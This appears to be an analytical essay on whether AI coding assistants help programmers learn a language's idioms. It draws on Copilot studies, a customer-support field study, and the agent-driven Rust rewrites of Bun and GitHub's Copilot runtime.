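Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that using agents to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, which checks that something the programmer expects is true. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the code inside its brackets always runs. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks similar, but the compiler removes the whole line from release builds. One such line also added a file to a list that Bun needed, so the feature worked in test builds but sometimes failed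 in the released version.

Experienced Rust programmers customarily keep necessary work out of `debug_assert!`, so knowing the custom would have prevented the fault. Knowing the reason for it would be safer still, because the same mistake can take other forms. Rust also has rules with no counterpart in Zig. Its compiler must be able to tell how long each piece of data stays in use, and before the port, Sumner had agents work this out for every field in Bun's data structures. The first step of the argument is therefore partly right, but an assistant that taught only customs would leave out much of what makes a new language difficult.

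### Whether models write idiomatic code

Early versions of Copilot mostly didn't suggest idiomatic code. Pudari and Ernst tested Copilot on 25 of the most popular Python idioms. For each one, they typed a comment describing the task and as little code as possible, as a novice might, and looked at Copilot's ten suggestions. The first suggestion was idiomatic for two of the 25. The idiomatic version appeared lower in the list for eight more, and not at all for the other 15. Copilot did about as badly on 25 good practices in JavaScript, where its first suggestion was correct for three.

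Pudari and Ernst suspected that clumsy versions were more common in the public code that Copilot had learned from. If so, a novice would have picked up the average habits of public code rather than those of experts. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a newer Copilot model trained on selected "modern, idiomatic" code from nearly 10 million repositories. That should reduce the problem, but a description of the training doesn't show whether it did.

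For the argument to hold, a model only needs to improve code when asked, even if its first attempt isn't idiomatic. *Copilot-in-the-Loop* (2024) provides some early evidence that models could do this. It collected 102 examples of poor style or structure in Python code that Copilot had written, and found that Copilot's chat assistant showed promise in fixing them.

The Elixir learner had a similar experience with Copilot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The generated code usually worked, but it was seldom idiomatic unless the learner asked for a rewrite in a particular style. The model tended to use if/else where Elixir programmers often write several versions of a function, each with a condition for when it applies. A learner has to know this style exists before they can ask for it.

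A general request for better code may not overcome that difficulty. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and retested some of the methods. When a model had only one attempt, instructions to write high-quality code led to more warnings from automatic checkers and hardly changed the code's complexity or its ratings from AI judges. Having a model write several versions and choosing among them worked better. The Elixir learner's requests may have succeeded because they named a specific change.

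Newer models write better code overall. Kadam tested 13 current models and found that the more capable ones wrote code that was easier to maintain. The review counts idiomatic style as part of maintainability, alongside naming, structure and complexity, so it doesn't show how much the idioms improved. Kadam also cites research in which agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy as that of 473 open-source Python projects. A learner who imitated the agents' code might pick up current idioms along with a habit of writing too much.

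Older results should carry little weight now. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) analysed 492 pieces of code, but they came from three open models far weaker than those of late 2026. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026), a paper on translating C into Rust, still mentions problems with idiomatic and readable code, but only as background. Repeating Pudari and Ernst's 25 tests with a current model would take little effort and be much more informative. In a popular language such as Python, a current model would probably do far better than Copilot did. Less common languages are a harder test because models have less code to learn from.

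No model can learn a project's own conventions from other people's code. At GitHub, people who know the conventions for the Rust part of the Copilot development kit teach them to agents through written rules. A copy of these rules, GitHub's *Rust Coding Skill*, ranks readability first, then correctness, then speed, and tells agents to add new kinds of error to one existing list instead of creating separate lists.

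### Whether people learn idioms from an assistant

Programmers must write their own code before an assistant can correct it. Someone learning Python could write the four-line loop, ask how an experienced Python programmer would write it and why, and then write the next filter from memory. This uses the assistant as a tutor. In the Trio trial, developers who asked for explanations and kept asking questions did about as well on the quiz as those without AI.

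It also takes discipline to keep asking for corrections when the same tool will write the code. In *Should People Learning to Code Use AI?*, the programmer Dave Thomas describes telling an assistant, with little success, to help only with basic structures and leave the larger organization of the program to him. Thomas thinks people develop intuition about code by making mistakes and being frustrated by them, and he recommends that they use AI only for things they have already begun to understand.

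Sumner learned Zig in much that way. Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, and that his early results were mediocre but he learned a great deal. His case shows that people can learn a language well without an assistant's corrections, though not that he would have learned less with them.

The nearest field evidence that people retain something from an assistant's suggestions comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers whose company introduced an assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, which workers could send, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The November 2024 version of the paper reports a 30% gain for less skilled and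 less experienced workers. With the assistant, workers with two months' experience did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

Workers kept some of this gain when the assistant went down unexpectedly. The lasting gain was larger among those who had used the assistant more and followed its suggestions more closely, which suggests that they had learned from them.

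There are good reasons to think idioms could spread in the same way. Like useful phrases in a support chat, they are short, come up often and can be imitated before they are fully understood. The support assistant also improved workers' English, especially outside the United States, though some of the better English may have been the assistant's own text. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in a university course, notes that the support assistant learned from the conversations of successful workers. A general coding model, by contrast, learns from a much wider mixture of code.

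But support workers took part in every conversation, unlike programmers who delegate whole tasks to agents. Support workers could also reuse a good phrase in the next chat, whereas a programmer may not need the same idiom again for weeks. Autocomplete is closer to the support tool, since it offers short suggestions while someone is working. The support workers also chose how closely to follow the assistant, so those who followed it most may already have been keener to learn.

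The outages showed how quickly people could do familiar work, while the quiz in the Trio trial tested whether people understood code. Someone could learn to write list comprehensions faster by imitation and still be unable to explain why Trio needs a function rather than the result of calling it. The support study is therefore better evidence that people can learn common patterns from an assistant than that they can learn a language's underlying rules.

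*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that support workers who had an assistant at the start of a chat also responded faster later in the chat, when it was no longer available. This may be because the conversation had started better, so it isn't evidence of lasting learning.

To test this directly, researchers could ask experienced programmers to write code by hand in a language new to them, with an assistant correcting the work of half the group. A month later, everyone would write code without AI, and the researchers would count the idioms they used and measure how long they took. The main trials of programmers have instead tested recall, comprehension or problem-solving.

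### Two rewrites in Rust

Two projects from 2026 are strong evidence against the other half of the argument, that writing code is the less valuable use, at least when the work is moving an existing program to another language. Sumner moved Bun to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many memory-handling errors that had caused crashes. GitHub used agents to move the program that runs Copilot's own agent from TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) and *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) summarize GitHub's project.

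| | Bun | Copilot's agent program |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Lead engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| How the code was merged | One change of over a million lines | 128 pull requests |

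Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others received the result with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. Sumner mostly watched the output, and when the agents kept making the same mistake, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code himself. He merged the result once it passed all of Bun's tests, which contain more than a million checks. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release. By July, Willison had found traces of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, which suggested that it was already running on very many computers.

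Stephen Toub led the GitHub project and put his own time at about three weeks, but teammates connected the new program to other software and reviewed the changes (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026), so "one engineer" is slightly misleading. No person read all 800,000 lines. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

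The Bun project is an especially awkward case for the teaching argument because Sumner chose to make the Rust look like a direct translation of the Zig, leaving more idiomatic code until after the release. People who knew the old program could then understand the new one and compare the two side by side. Unfamiliar idioms would have made the code harder for that team to check.

Sumner still wants idiomatic Rust eventually, partly to reduce the amount of code in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't make its usual guarantees about memory. These blocks contain about 27,000 of the roughly 780,000 lines. Some are needed to connect Bun to software in C and C++, but Sumner expects their number to fall as the team makes the code more idiomatic.

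Both accounts come from sources with a commercial interest in the tools. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. The estimates of the time needed without AI are also guesses. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite, so it should be valued by what the new version is worth to users, not by three engineers' salaries.

Rewrites also suit agents unusually well. As Engineer's Codex explains, the old program serves as a specification, so agents can check whether the new one does the same thing, although they may miss undocumented behaviour. A team designing something new often has nothing comparable to check against, which helps explain why Demirer and colleagues found only a modest rise in releases despite the huge increase in code. The two rewrites show only that writing code can sometimes be an assistant's most valuable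 use.

They also raise doubts about how long knowledge of a language's idioms will remain useful. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded from the Bun project that programming languages have become interchangeable and that even Rust is expendable. If a team can change languages in two weeks, idioms that took its members a year to learn may soon be of little use. Hashimoto goes too far if he means that knowing a language no longer matters, since Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should correspond to Rust ones. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun by hand, starting with a translation from another language. But the doubt is reasonable, and it weakens the claim that what a programmer learns will last.

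### Who gains most from learning idioms

The value of learning idioms depends on how much code a person still writes. Suppose someone spends 200 hours a year writing code in a new language, and knowing its idioms would cut that time by 10%, saving 20 hours. An agent that halved the time for the same work would save 100 hours. If agents took over nine tenths of the writing, the idioms would save only 2 hours a year on the rest. These figures are invented and leave out any benefit to reading and checking code. Programmers can also both learn idioms and use agents, so they seldom need to choose.

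The argument is strongest for experienced programmers who are learning a language they expect to use for years. They already understand loops, functions and errors, so they can concentrate on what is different. They can also test an assistant's correction and recognize when it has changed what the code does. The support study is consistent with this, even though the least experienced workers gained most. Those workers could already hold a conversation but lacked the practices of a particular job, and an experienced programmer in a new language is in a similar position.

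Complete beginners have more basic things to learn than idioms. A beginner who sees only the list comprehension may never learn how a program goes through a list one item at a time, and so may get stuck when a task doesn't fit the idiom. Thomas suggests learning several ways to add up a list before letting an assistant write the code. The argument is also weak for people who need a language only once, and for experts who already know its customs. In the support study, the most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

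### Idioms and code review

People who mainly review agents' code need to recognize idioms more than they need to produce them. A familiar pattern is quicker to read, and a departure from it may be a sign of a mistake. A reviewer who knew the custom about `debug_assert!` would have had a good chance of noticing the fault in Bun, even though the line looked like the original. *AI Assisted Coding Is Changing More Than Our Output*, a post on Adobe's developer blog, lists idiomatic style among the things programmers now have to judge, along with correctness, security and ease of maintenance.

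Automatic style checkers can find many unidiomatic lines, so teaching reviewers to spot those is worth less. Knowing which conventions prevent bugs, and why, is more useful because reviewers can turn that knowledge into instructions for agents. This also helps with code that nobody will read line by line, as in both Rust rewrites.

A programmer who knows the idioms still needs to know what the program should do. The line `cheap = [fare for fare in fares if fare < 20]` is idiomatic, but if a ferry company uses it to select fares for a discount that also covers fares of exactly 20 euros, it is wrong. A reviewer can catch the error only by knowing the company's rules.
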